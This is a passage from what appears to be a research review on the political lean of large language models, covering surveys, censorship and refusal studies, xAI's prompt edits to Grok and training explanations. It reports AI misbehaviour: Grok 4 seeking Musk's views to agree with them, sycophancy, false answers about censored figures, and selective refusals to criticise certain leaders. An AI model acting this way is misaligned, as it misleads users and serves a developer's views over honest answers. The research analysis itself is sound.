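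DeepSeek moved in the opposite direction. The readers saw it as neutral in 2025, but a year later 70% of its answers in the Post's test were left-only. The two tests used different versions and asked different things, so we can infer little about DeepSeek's politics from the change. It does mean that any ranking of developers by slant is unlikely to hold for long. Google is the exception in these comparisons, staying at the balanced end, though even its models go far to the left when a questionnaire forces them to choose.

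Readers' perceptions are a limited measure of slant, because people can mistake an accurate statement for a partisan one. Hall accepts that what readers see as neutral may not be correct. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by choosing questions about values, which evidence cannot settle. Human ratings also have an advantage over ratings by models. Hall reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of Americans reading the same text. That is a reason for some caution about the second scoring of GPT-5.5 and Claude, in which two other models judged the overall lean. It matters less for the argument-salience study, where the judge only had to find particular arguments.

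Instructing the models to be neutral made their answers seem less slanted, especially to Republicans. The models then used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and readers said they would be more willing to use the models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they considered unslanted. The models could evidently write answers that seemed less slanted but did not do so by default, even though most readers would have preferred them.

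### Writing tasks in Swedish

Before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models 77 kinds of writing task. The tasks came from a collection based on real user requests and included policy analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. They combined each one with 107 proposals from three Swedish voting advice applications, such as introducing an aviation tax or a third legal gender.

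Each combination came in three versions, with neutral, positive or negative wording. That makes 107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 texts in total. The models largely complied when a prompt asked them to write for or against a proposal, so each model's responses to the 8,239 neutral prompts are the best guide to its default positions.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presents its results as reassuring. The models showed no clear preference for any party. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, and GPT wrote neutral or ambivalent texts more often than the others. Only Grok stood out, on migration, crime and gender.

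ChatGPT's result is almost the reverse of that in the Post's test, where GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sided answers of the six models. The Swedish study used a version labelled only as OpenAI's latest chat model in May 2026, so the models may not be identical. The tasks were also very different, and a policy memo has room for arguments that won't fit in 30 words. One-sidedness seems to depend on the task as well as the developer.

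Within this "middle ground", all six models, including Grok, were closest to the same party, the centre-left Social Democrats. But for each model on its own, the differences in distance between the parties were not statistically significant after Bruinsma and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

Six matching results are more informative than one, however. If each model's closest party were picked at random from the eight in parliament, all six would match about once in 33,000 attempts. The models aren't independent, so a match is much more likely than that. A model that writes many balanced texts could also end up near the Social Democrats because that party's positions are more moderate than those of other parties. The result is therefore consistent with a shared left lean in Swedish but doesn't establish one, and testing each model separately is a poor way to detect it.

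Bruinsma and colleagues' study left out conversation history. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months may get different texts from those they collected, particularly if the model has inferred the user's politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* looks at real use and estimates that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. But that is a share of all responses, most of which presumably have nothing to do with politics.

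### Beneath the average

Grok's departures on migration, crime and gender show that an average can hide disagreement between topics. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, looked for such disagreement in 43 models. The models voted on 1,221 bills as if they were members of Congress, ruled on 1,749 Supreme Court cases as if they were justices and answered 46 questions from a large survey of American voters. This let the researchers place the models on the same scales as real politicians, judges and voters.

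Many models looked moderate overall, often because strong positions on different topics cancelled out. A single model could be to the left of committed Democrats on one topic and to the right of committed Republicans on another. Most models were about as inconsistent as the median voter. The models chose from fixed answers while playing a role, so the results don't show what a user would read, although Aldahoul and colleagues got broadly similar results without the role. The results do suggest that "left-leaning" summarizes a model's positions across many issues but poorly predicts its position on any single one.

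Word choice can also reveal a lean without asking a model for its opinion. Rozado compared models' texts with speeches in Congress using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use every word equally often and grows as their vocabularies diverge. All the conversational models were closer to Democratic legislators than to Republican ones, as were base models, but by a smaller margin. Two models tuned to be partisan, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, gave the expected results, so the measure does detect political differences. A shared vocabulary is still weaker evidence than a shared position, since a text can use the Democrats' preferred terms to argue against their views.

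Models also handle political text written by other people, such as news articles. Sakhawat and colleagues had the models in their audit label articles by political leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones, and they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Overuse of the label "left" would fit these results better than the models' own lean would, because a model that treated its own left-of-centre position as the middle should label neutral articles as right-leaning. A model could overuse the label whatever its score on the Political Compass.

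## Differences between developers and countries

Models that agree about taxes and the death penalty can still disagree about Taiwan or Xi Jinping. Much of the evidence that models differ politically comes from subjects like these, on which a developer's home country matters a good deal. The rest comes from companies that have tried to give a chatbot different politics.

### Descriptions of political figures

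*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) looked for political differences among 19 models by having them describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, rather than asking for their opinions. Six of the models came from American companies, four from Chinese ones, and the rest from France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Each model wrote in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as it supported. The journal npj Artificial Intelligence later published the study.

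The researchers first gave the model a plain request about each person, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden". In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated the writer's probable opinion of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers converted these ratings into numbers from 0 to 1. They also tagged each figure using a scheme that political scientists developed for party manifestos, with tags such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. Averaging the ratings by tag gave a profile of 61 numbers for each combination of model and language.

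One dimension, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between these profiles. Gemini was near the progressive end, and two Arabic-oriented models, Jais and Silma, were at the conservative end. Profiles were also more progressive in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. Russian models gave higher ratings to people associated with nationalisation and traditional morality, and Chinese models rated critics of China especially low. The contrast was even greater between Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher, while the Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian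 and Chinese leaders higher.

These regional profiles are relative, so it is easy to read too much into them. Suppose Western models rate human rights campaigners at 0.80 and supporters of nationalisation at 0.50, while Chinese models rate them at 0.70 and 0.60. The averages are 0.75 and 0.55. Relative to those averages, the Chinese models score −0.05 on human rights and +0.05 on nationalisation, so they appear to favour nationalisation even though they rate the campaigners more highly. Models from two countries can have different relative profiles and both be liberal.

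The title also claims more than the study shows. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes, and a Chinese developer may simply train on more Chinese text, which could affect a model's answers in every language. The differences among American models only partly fit the title. Gemini was the most progressive and Grok 1.5 was at the opposite end, as the companies' reputations would suggest. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were close to Grok, and few people would say that those companies share Elon Musk's ideology. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was. Buyl and colleagues attributed this to Alibaba's international ambitions, which have more to do with its customers than its beliefs.

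Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, accepts that the effects may be fairly small in isolation but expects them to matter at scale. In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), he argues that nobody can define neutrality. He would rather have regulators prevent AI monopolies than enforce a particular political position.

### Censorship in Chinese models

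In China, the state is an obvious source of differences. Since August 2023, it has required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must also register their services before launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

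In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that it had censored on social media. They aimed to ask each model every question in 100 separate conversations.

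When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8%. DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22% of the time, compared with 8.3% for BaiChuan and ChatGLM and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This could be an ordinary error by a model with little information about him, but either way it hides the truth from the user.

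Pan and Xu considered two innocent explanations. If the only cause were that censored subjects are missing from Chinese training text, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. If Chinese models were simply less capable, they should also have done badly on the 30 less sensitive questions, but the differences mostly shrank there.

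ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, came out before the rules took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, though Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low rate. Three of their four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models and found that all three groups included models that refused to discuss some political subjects or selectively omitted information. This censorship mostly concerned matters sensitive to the provider's domestic audience. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers more favourable to the Chinese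 government when the user wrote in Chinese than when the user wrote in English.

### Criticism of leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) found a similar reluctance in models from both countries. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Researchers asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

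On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The requests were all in English and came from Australia, so the law where the user was does not explain the difference. Refusal rates varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
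| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The developer's nationality explains little of the variation in these figures. DeepSeek's two models resemble Llama and Gemini 3 Pro, while Google's two models differ considerably from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. In some refusals it cited a rule against criticising any political leader, but it evidently did not apply that rule to Trump.

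Taiwan had the highest refusal rate of the permissive places. The Board's breakdown for Taiwan appears to have swapped the labels of Google's and DeepSeek's models. It lists Gemini 3 Flash's refusal rate as 25% for Taiwan and 2.6% for the other four places, which averages (25 + 4 × 2.6) ÷ 5 = 7.1%. That matches DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate in the same report and contradicts Gemini 3 Flash's rate of zero. If the labels were swapped, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused about ten times as often for Taiwan as for the other permissive places, but still less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (47.5%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (82.5%). An American company's models therefore refused to criticize Taiwan's authorities more often than a Chinese company's model did, which is hard to explain by either company's ideology.

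A refusal doesn't mean the model approves of the leader. The researchers also asked for yes-or-no opinions, and models that answered were more likely to say users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive government, and nearly always cited human rights. But models were less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive governments than permissive ones, often because of the danger to protesters. The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals, and caution about users' safety may account for many of them.

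### Why the differences fit inside one quadrant

The Political Compass has statements on taxes, sexuality and punishment but none on Taiwan, Hong Kong or any current leader, so a model can follow Beijing's position on those topics without affecting its score. One statement concerns one-party rule, but a single answer moves the social score so little that a model could defend one-party rule and still score well inside the libertarian-left quadrant.

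The score also doesn't count refusals, because researchers who use the test usually force an answer. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick can therefore have almost the same position on the compass, as they did in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, even though a DeepSeek model declined to discuss a third of Pan and Xu's questions.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, found much the same division in 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East. Most of the models leaned left or centre-left on polarised subjects such as abortion and immigration. They varied more in how they engaged with less partisan subjects, including foreign policy. The models in these studies therefore agree mainly about the domestic controversies of Western democracies, and this agreement cannot be assumed to extend to world politics.

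### Open and closed models

Developers also differ in whether they let others download their models. Sakhawat and colleagues found that closed models, which users can reach only through the developer or its partners, were more culturally progressive than open ones, averaging 4.54 for progressivism on SapplyValues compared with 2.58. They suggest that closed models get more safety training. Barmettler found no such difference on Swiss policy questions, and Peng and colleagues report that openness did not strongly predict a model's behaviour.

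The gap between closed and open models is probably real in this sample, but it is smaller and less certain than the comparison suggests. The comparison used 110 runs from 11 models in each group, although the audit lists 13 open and 13 closed models. Averaging the published scores of all 26 gives 4.4 for closed models and 2.9 for open ones. The significance test also treated ten runs of one model as ten independent cases, which put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance at less than one in a trillion trillion. Counting each model once raises that probability to about 1%.

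Openness itself may explain little of the difference between open and closed models. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scores 4.4, the same as the average of the company's seven closed models. Those seven make up more than half of the closed group, so comparing open and closed models partly means comparing OpenAI with other developers. The closed models average only 3.1 after excluding OpenAI's models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

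Size could also play a part, since the best closed models are probably larger than most open ones. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat and found the strongest left lean in the larger models. The audit's evidence for this explanation is mixed. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini score about 5 on progressivism and the smaller GPT-4.1 nano only 1.7, but Llama 3's small and large versions have nearly identical scores. Peng and colleagues found that size, like openness, was a weak predictor.

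Studies may disagree largely because they measure different things. Closed and open models in the audit are much closer on economics than on culture, averaging −4.1 and −3.3 on the Political Compass's economic axis. A questionnaire that mixes taxes, transport and social policy could easily miss a difference confined to culture.

### xAI's changes to Grok

Musk promotes Grok as politically neutral, but its answers often frustrated him because he considered them too "woke". In 2025, xAI repeatedly rewrote Grok's system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Editing the prompt is quick and cheap because it doesn't change the model.

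| Date in 2025 | Change to the public version of Grok |
|---|---|
| May | An employee adds a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval, and xAI soon disables it |
| 6 July | xAI tells Grok to make politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated, and to assume that the media are biased |
| 8 July | xAI removes the instruction on politically incorrect claims |
| 11 July | xAI tells Grok not to trust the mainstream media blindly |
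| 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows politically incorrect answers |

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported the instruction about media bias on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. By then Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) links this behaviour to the weekend's update. xAI apologised and blamed unwanted instructions in the prompt. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok’s horrific behavior*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them.

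When users asked the newly released Grok 4 for its opinion, it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what Musk or xAI had said so that it could agree with them, according to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025). For a while, users could therefore have received Musk's or xAI's views when they asked for the model's. xAI responded by adding an instruction to rely on independent analysis.

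The New York Times measured the effect of the prompts by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the instructions that xAI had used at different times. Grok's answer on the number of genders changed from potentially infinite on 8 July to only two on 11 July. By then, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025).

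A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without the public version's instructions, gave answers much like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* concludes that the public version's slant came from deliberate editorial choices. That seems right for July 2025, but the public version's prompt doesn't explain the later surveys that placed versions of Grok near the economic centre or to its right. Sakhawat and colleagues, for instance, gave Grok 4.1 Fast their own instructions through a developer interface, and it scored +3.0. xAI had probably changed the model's training as well.

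Grok's economic views shifted much more easily than its cultural views in both kinds of evidence. On SapplyValues, Grok 4 is right of centre on economics but the second most culturally progressive of the 26 models, after Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI's later versions of Grok drifted back toward the centre on economics, and Grok 4.5 switched between left and right from run to run.

### Arya and the quadrants that remain empty

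Gab went further with Arya, which Brookings found conservative on both social and economic questions, so the usual default on social questions can be changed too. But Arya's answers were unreliable, and in the Washington Post's later test they leaned left more often than right.

Grok and Arya suggest that moving a model to a new political position is much easier than keeping it there. Researchers have shifted models with modest further training on partisan text, and xAI shifted half of Grok's answers with a few sentences. Neither xAI nor Arya's developer has yet shown a model that is conservative across subjects, consistent between conversations and free of embarrassing side effects. Few companies have tried, though, and xAI did much of its work in public and in a hurry, so a more patient developer might do better.

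As of late 2026, no widely used model has a stable default position in either right-hand quadrant. Grok has come closest, in the libertarian right, and its recommendations of Republican candidates show that it can give firmly conservative answers to questions about parties. Arya probably belongs in the authoritarian right, but it is a niche product.

The authoritarian left is nearly empty too. Cohere's Command R was just inside it in the audit, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* found this quadrant relatively hard to reach even when researchers tried to steer models there. The reason remains unclear. The Chinese models in these surveys score as libertarian. Jais and Silma, the Arabic-oriented models at the conservative end of Buyl and colleagues' map, may be more likely to have an authoritarian default, but Sakhawat and colleagues' audit included neither.

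## Training experiments: where a shared lean could come from

Few companies have set out to give a chatbot a political position, as xAI and Gab did, so most models' shared lean is probably a by-product of ordinary training. An explanation has to account for both the direction of the lean and its similarity across developers. Chinese and Western models give similar answers even to Swiss policy questions, but differ on Taiwan and Xi Jinping. The possible causes, several of which may operate at once, are the text that base models learn from, post-training in general, the people who rate answers, training for accuracy and harmlessness, model size, and text written by other models.

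### Shared training text

A base model learns to predict text, and in doing so it learns which opinions people tend to express. Developers draw much of their training text from the same public web. If the web leans left, models from every developer could start out with a similar lean before they are trained on human ratings of their answers.

Feng and colleagues made the early case for this explanation in 2023. They trained existing models further on partisan text and found that the slant of the text predicted how the models behaved on contested topics, according to the summary in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026). The experiment showed that training text can change a model's behaviour on these topics, but it couldn't show that ordinary training text leans one way, because the researchers deliberately chose partisan text.

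In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined ordinary text from six public datasets used to train three open models. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset. Two language models, one from the Gemma family and one from Qwen, labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

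| Dataset | Model and training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, end of base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, base | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, base | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Dolci SFT | OLMo 3, example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Dolci DPO | OLMo 3, comparisons of answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

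Most of the text is not political. Among the political documents, left-leaning ones outnumber right-leaning ones in all six datasets, by a modest margin in the text used to train base models and a much larger one in the text used for post-training.

Small labelling errors can change the ratios substantially, because about 95% of the base-model training documents are neutral. If the labelling models wrongly called 1% of the neutral documents left-leaning, the true ratio in Dolma 3 would be about 1.3 instead of 1.8. This error is plausible, since the models in Sakhawat and colleagues' audit often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. But in Ceron and colleagues' checks, the labelling models missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, which would make the ratios too low. Ceron and colleagues also sorted news articles by the outlet's known leaning, without a labelling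 model, and again found a left-leaning majority in the three datasets where they tried it.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the text with the models. For each of eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter migration rules, they calculated the stance of a dataset:

stance = (documents in favour − documents against) ÷ (documents in favour + documents against)

If 300 documents favour a larger welfare state and 100 oppose it, the stance is (300 − 100) ÷ 400, or 0.5. The models' stances come from 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements from European voting advice applications. The stances in the documents and in the answers correlated at 0.88 on average.

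This correlation would be high even if models did not copy their training text. The list mixes policies the left usually supports with policies it usually opposes, so any left-leaning text will match any left-leaning model, even one that was not trained on it. The four datasets for base models also correlate with one another at 0.96, so OLMo 3 would presumably match Falcon's training text almost as well as its own.

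The similarity between the datasets does more to explain why models from different developers resemble each other. Ceron and colleagues chose three models whose training text doesn't overlap, yet the text leaned the same way on all eight policies. Developers may therefore end up with similar models without sharing any training documents. The analysis covers only English text, so it explains less about models trained mostly on Chinese text.

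### Before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it should show which stage adds the lean, but base models answer questionnaires so badly that their scores in Rozado's 2024 study mostly looked random. Rozado suggested that post-training may add the lean, or that the training text may supply a lean that becomes visible only once the model has learned to answer questions. He called his results inconclusive, but Hagendorff's *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) cites both him and Faulborn and colleagues for the view that post-training appears to introduce the lean.

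To avoid unusable replies, Sakhawat and colleagues checked the probability that each of two sizes of Llama 3 assigned to every permitted answer, and counted the most probable one instead of asking the model for a reply.

| Questionnaire and axis | 8B base | 8B tuned | 70B base | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political Compass, economic (negative = left) | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −4.2 |
| Political Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | −4.6 | −1.3 | −4.3 | −2.7 |
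| SapplyValues, economic (negative = left) | −2.0 | −3.0 | +2.3 | −1.7 |
| SapplyValues, cultural (positive = progressive) | 0.0 | +2.2 | −3.1 | +2.8 |
| 8Values, economic (above 50 = left) | 41.0 | 62.2 | 50.6 | 66.0 |
| 8Values, civil (above 50 = liberty) | 58.2 | 46.9 | 56.6 | 51.2 |

Post-training moved both models left on economics on all three questionnaires. But both base models were already strongly libertarian on the Political Compass, and post-training made them less so. This suggests that post-training doesn't create the whole libertarian-left profile.

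But the base models' libertarian scores may have nothing to do with politics. Both models are within 0.7 points of (0, −4.4), roughly where a respondent who strongly disagrees with every statement should land, so they may assign the highest probability to "strongly disagree" for almost any statement. The larger base model also scores as culturally conservative on SapplyValues, whereas the models in the audit that scored as libertarian on the Political Compass tended to be culturally progressive. The table may therefore be comparing a real political lean with a tendency to choose the same answer regardless of the statement.

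The evidence from OLMo 3 is clearer because Ceron and colleagues tested six versions of each statement, two of which reversed its meaning. A habit of disagreeing would therefore have only a third of its usual effect on the average. The base model leaned the same way as the finished assistant, but more weakly, and it had no significant stance on two of the eight policies. At least in this model family, the lean seems to have existed before post-training and grown stronger during it. Rozado later found a very mild left lean in base models, which also suggests that the lean begins before post-training.

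Post-training seems to make different developers' models diverge in their attitudes to countries. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 short scenarios about two countries in conflict, such as one country shooting down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace. They asked seven base models and their tuned versions which country had acted more justifiably, swapped the countries' order and roles, and kept the 31 scenarios with consistent results. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, while the tuned version favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models shifted against China and three of the four Chinese models shifted toward it, but only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. Six of the seven models therefore fit the pattern, though if each shift were random, a split at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about one time in eight.

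Qwen's preference persisted when Bladon and Bent replaced the real country names with invented ones. It rated Zhaodong, which sounds Chinese, the highest and Bretherland, which sounds English, the lowest.

A base model that always picks the same letter would also look neutral in this experiment. Bladon and Bent accept that post-training may have revealed preferences that the base models already had. If post-training created those preferences instead, any explanation of the shared lean has to account for the same stage of training producing different attitudes to China but similar attitudes to taxes. This would suggest that developers' post-training is much more alike on domestic questions than on foreign ones.

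Post-training may also inflate the measured lean indirectly, by making models sycophantic. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow cues about the answer a user expects, so the sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel blame for part of the lean probably arises in post-training.

### Human raters

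In post-training, people's ratings of answers shape the reward model, which scores the chatbot's replies. If the raters lean left, or follow guidelines written by people who do, the reward model will tend to give left-leaning answers higher scores, even if nobody intends it. Rozado warns against taking his results as evidence that companies deliberately inject their politics, and suggests that annotators' instructions or prevailing cultural norms could have the same effect.

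Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues provided early evidence in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), using questions from Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. They found that base models tended to start further right and shifted left after further training, according to a summary in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024). This fits the idea that raters are responsible, but developers also train for accuracy and harmlessness at this stage, which could also explain the shift.

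Fulay and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models, all trained on standard collections of human preferences, for a political lean. They had the models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

However, GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, and it leans left, so it may have made the left-leaning statement in each pair slightly more persuasive. A reward model also starts out as a base model, so its preferences could come from ordinary text instead of from raters, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) argues. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers could train copies of one base model separately on ratings from conservatives and from progressives, then measure how much the copies differ politically.

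If raters were the main cause, developers who hire raters in different countries should produce models with different leans. The split over China fits that prediction, but the agreement on taxes and abortion doesn't, unless raters in different countries share those views or work from similar guidelines.

### Accuracy and harmlessness

Hagendorff argues that a left lean is the unavoidable result of training a model to be honest and harmless. In his view, an honest model follows the best evidence and so contradicts climate-change denial and false claims about vaccines, which are more common on the far right. A harmless model avoids hate speech and discrimination, which reflects liberals' emphasis on harm and fairness. Developers' guidelines don't mention loyalty, authority or sanctity, which conservatives value alongside harm and fairness. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as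 a defect are in effect arguing against honest and harmless models.

Fulay and colleagues tested the part about honesty by training new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. The statements came from four collections, which covered science, facts about named people and things, difficult general questions, and everyday common sense. The researchers first removed the few examples with political content, including some about climate change. They used three model sizes, and in 11 of the 12 combinations of size and collection, the reward models preferred the left-leaning political statements.

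Style is one possible explanation. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to give lower scores to statements with those words. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a very simple model that looks only at sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar political pattern on the common-sense collection but not on the other three, so style probably explains only part of the result.

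The results by topic are the most informative part of the study. The table adds Fulay and colleagues' estimate of the general lean to their estimate for each topic. Negative numbers mean the reward models preferred the left-leaning statements. The two columns may not share a scale, so only comparisons within a column are safe.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
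| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Labour unions stand out in the right-hand column, and facts alone can't settle whether unions are good. If accuracy led to left-wing positions mainly through climate science, climate should stand out instead, although removing the climate examples may have made the climate figure smaller. On the death penalty, the reward models trained on facts preferred the right-leaning statements, whereas chatbots such as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argue against executions.

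Taxation is a problem for the raters explanation too, because both kinds of reward model slightly preferred the right-leaning side, whereas chatbots mostly lean left on economics. It is hard to see how either kind would have taught a chatbot to favour higher taxes on the rich, though these reward models are small and old, and a developer's current ones may behave differently.

Hagendorff's examples of honesty are also selective. Most economists are sceptical of rent control, for instance, so a model that follows expert opinion should side with the right on that question. Many statements in political questionnaires have no expert answer. And he assumes the lean doesn't come from the training text, which is hard to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' findings for OLMo 3.

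His point about harmlessness is stronger. Developers train models to avoid demeaning minorities, which could explain why even Grok, whose answers on markets differ from the other models', gives similarly progressive answers on culture. But a developer has to decide what counts as harm. Many conservatives consider legal cannabis harmful, and a model trained on their definition of harm would give quite different answers on the social axis. Training for harmlessness therefore makes the lean likely under developers' current definitions, but not inevitable.

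### Model size

Two other studies also found that larger models lean further left, as Exler and colleagues did. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) tested seven open models on the Political Compass, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse, in 14 languages and with 11 paraphrases of each statement. The larger models consistently leaned further toward the libertarian left, although results differed significantly between languages and model families. Fulay and colleagues' reward models also usually leaned further left as they got bigger.

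Larger models probably score further left because they are better at responding to what a statement means. Size itself has no political direction, so it can't be the source of the lean. Suppose a model would score −6 if it understood every statement, but it understands only half of them and answers the rest at random. It will score about −3. A larger model with the same lean and full understanding will score −6 and look twice as left-wing. The smallest Gemma model in *Navigating the digital spectrum* landed near the centre, which fits this explanation.

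If so, the size effect should fade once models understand every statement. That may be why Peng and colleagues found size to be a weak predictor across 43 models, and why Barmettler found no consistent shift from older to newer models on Swiss questions.

### Text written by other models

ChatGPT was the first widely popular chatbot, and other developers may have used its answers as examples in their own post-training. Rozado suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT's political lean could have spread to rival models this way. But he acknowledged that this would require all the models he tested to have been trained on enough of ChatGPT's answers to determine their politics.

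Text from one model can change another model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, training on data written mostly by Claude Opus 4 moved OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a long way across the Political Compass. But the researchers had asked Claude for answers with a particular slant. Training on another model's text could explain the shared lean only if ordinary answers, such as those about recipes or spreadsheets, also shifted a model's politics.

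Cloud and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that language models can transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* treats this as a risk when the same model writes the data and learns from it, and the study trained GPT-4.1 on text written by Claude partly to reduce that risk. If that is right, hidden signals would help explain why one company's models resemble each other, but much less why models from rival companies do.

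The evidence for copying between rivals is therefore circumstantial. If copying explains the shared lean, models trained on ChatGPT's answers should be politically closer to ChatGPT than models trained without them. Outsiders can rarely check this, because most developers don't disclose what their post-training data contain.

### Training models into other quadrants

Further training can undo the lean, whatever produces it. Rozado trained three versions of GPT-3.5 to have different politics. LeftWingGPT learned from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and from writers such as Joseph Stiglitz. RightWingGPT learned from *National Review*, *The American Conservative* and writers such as Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. GPT-3.5 also generated answers with the intended slant for each of these two versions to train on. LeftWingGPT's training data contained 34,434 snippets of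 text and RightWingGPT's contained 31,848, about seven million tokens (words or parts of words) each. Both versions moved to their intended sides on the questionnaires. The third, DepolarizingGPT, learned from material meant to integrate both sides and ended up closer to the centre.

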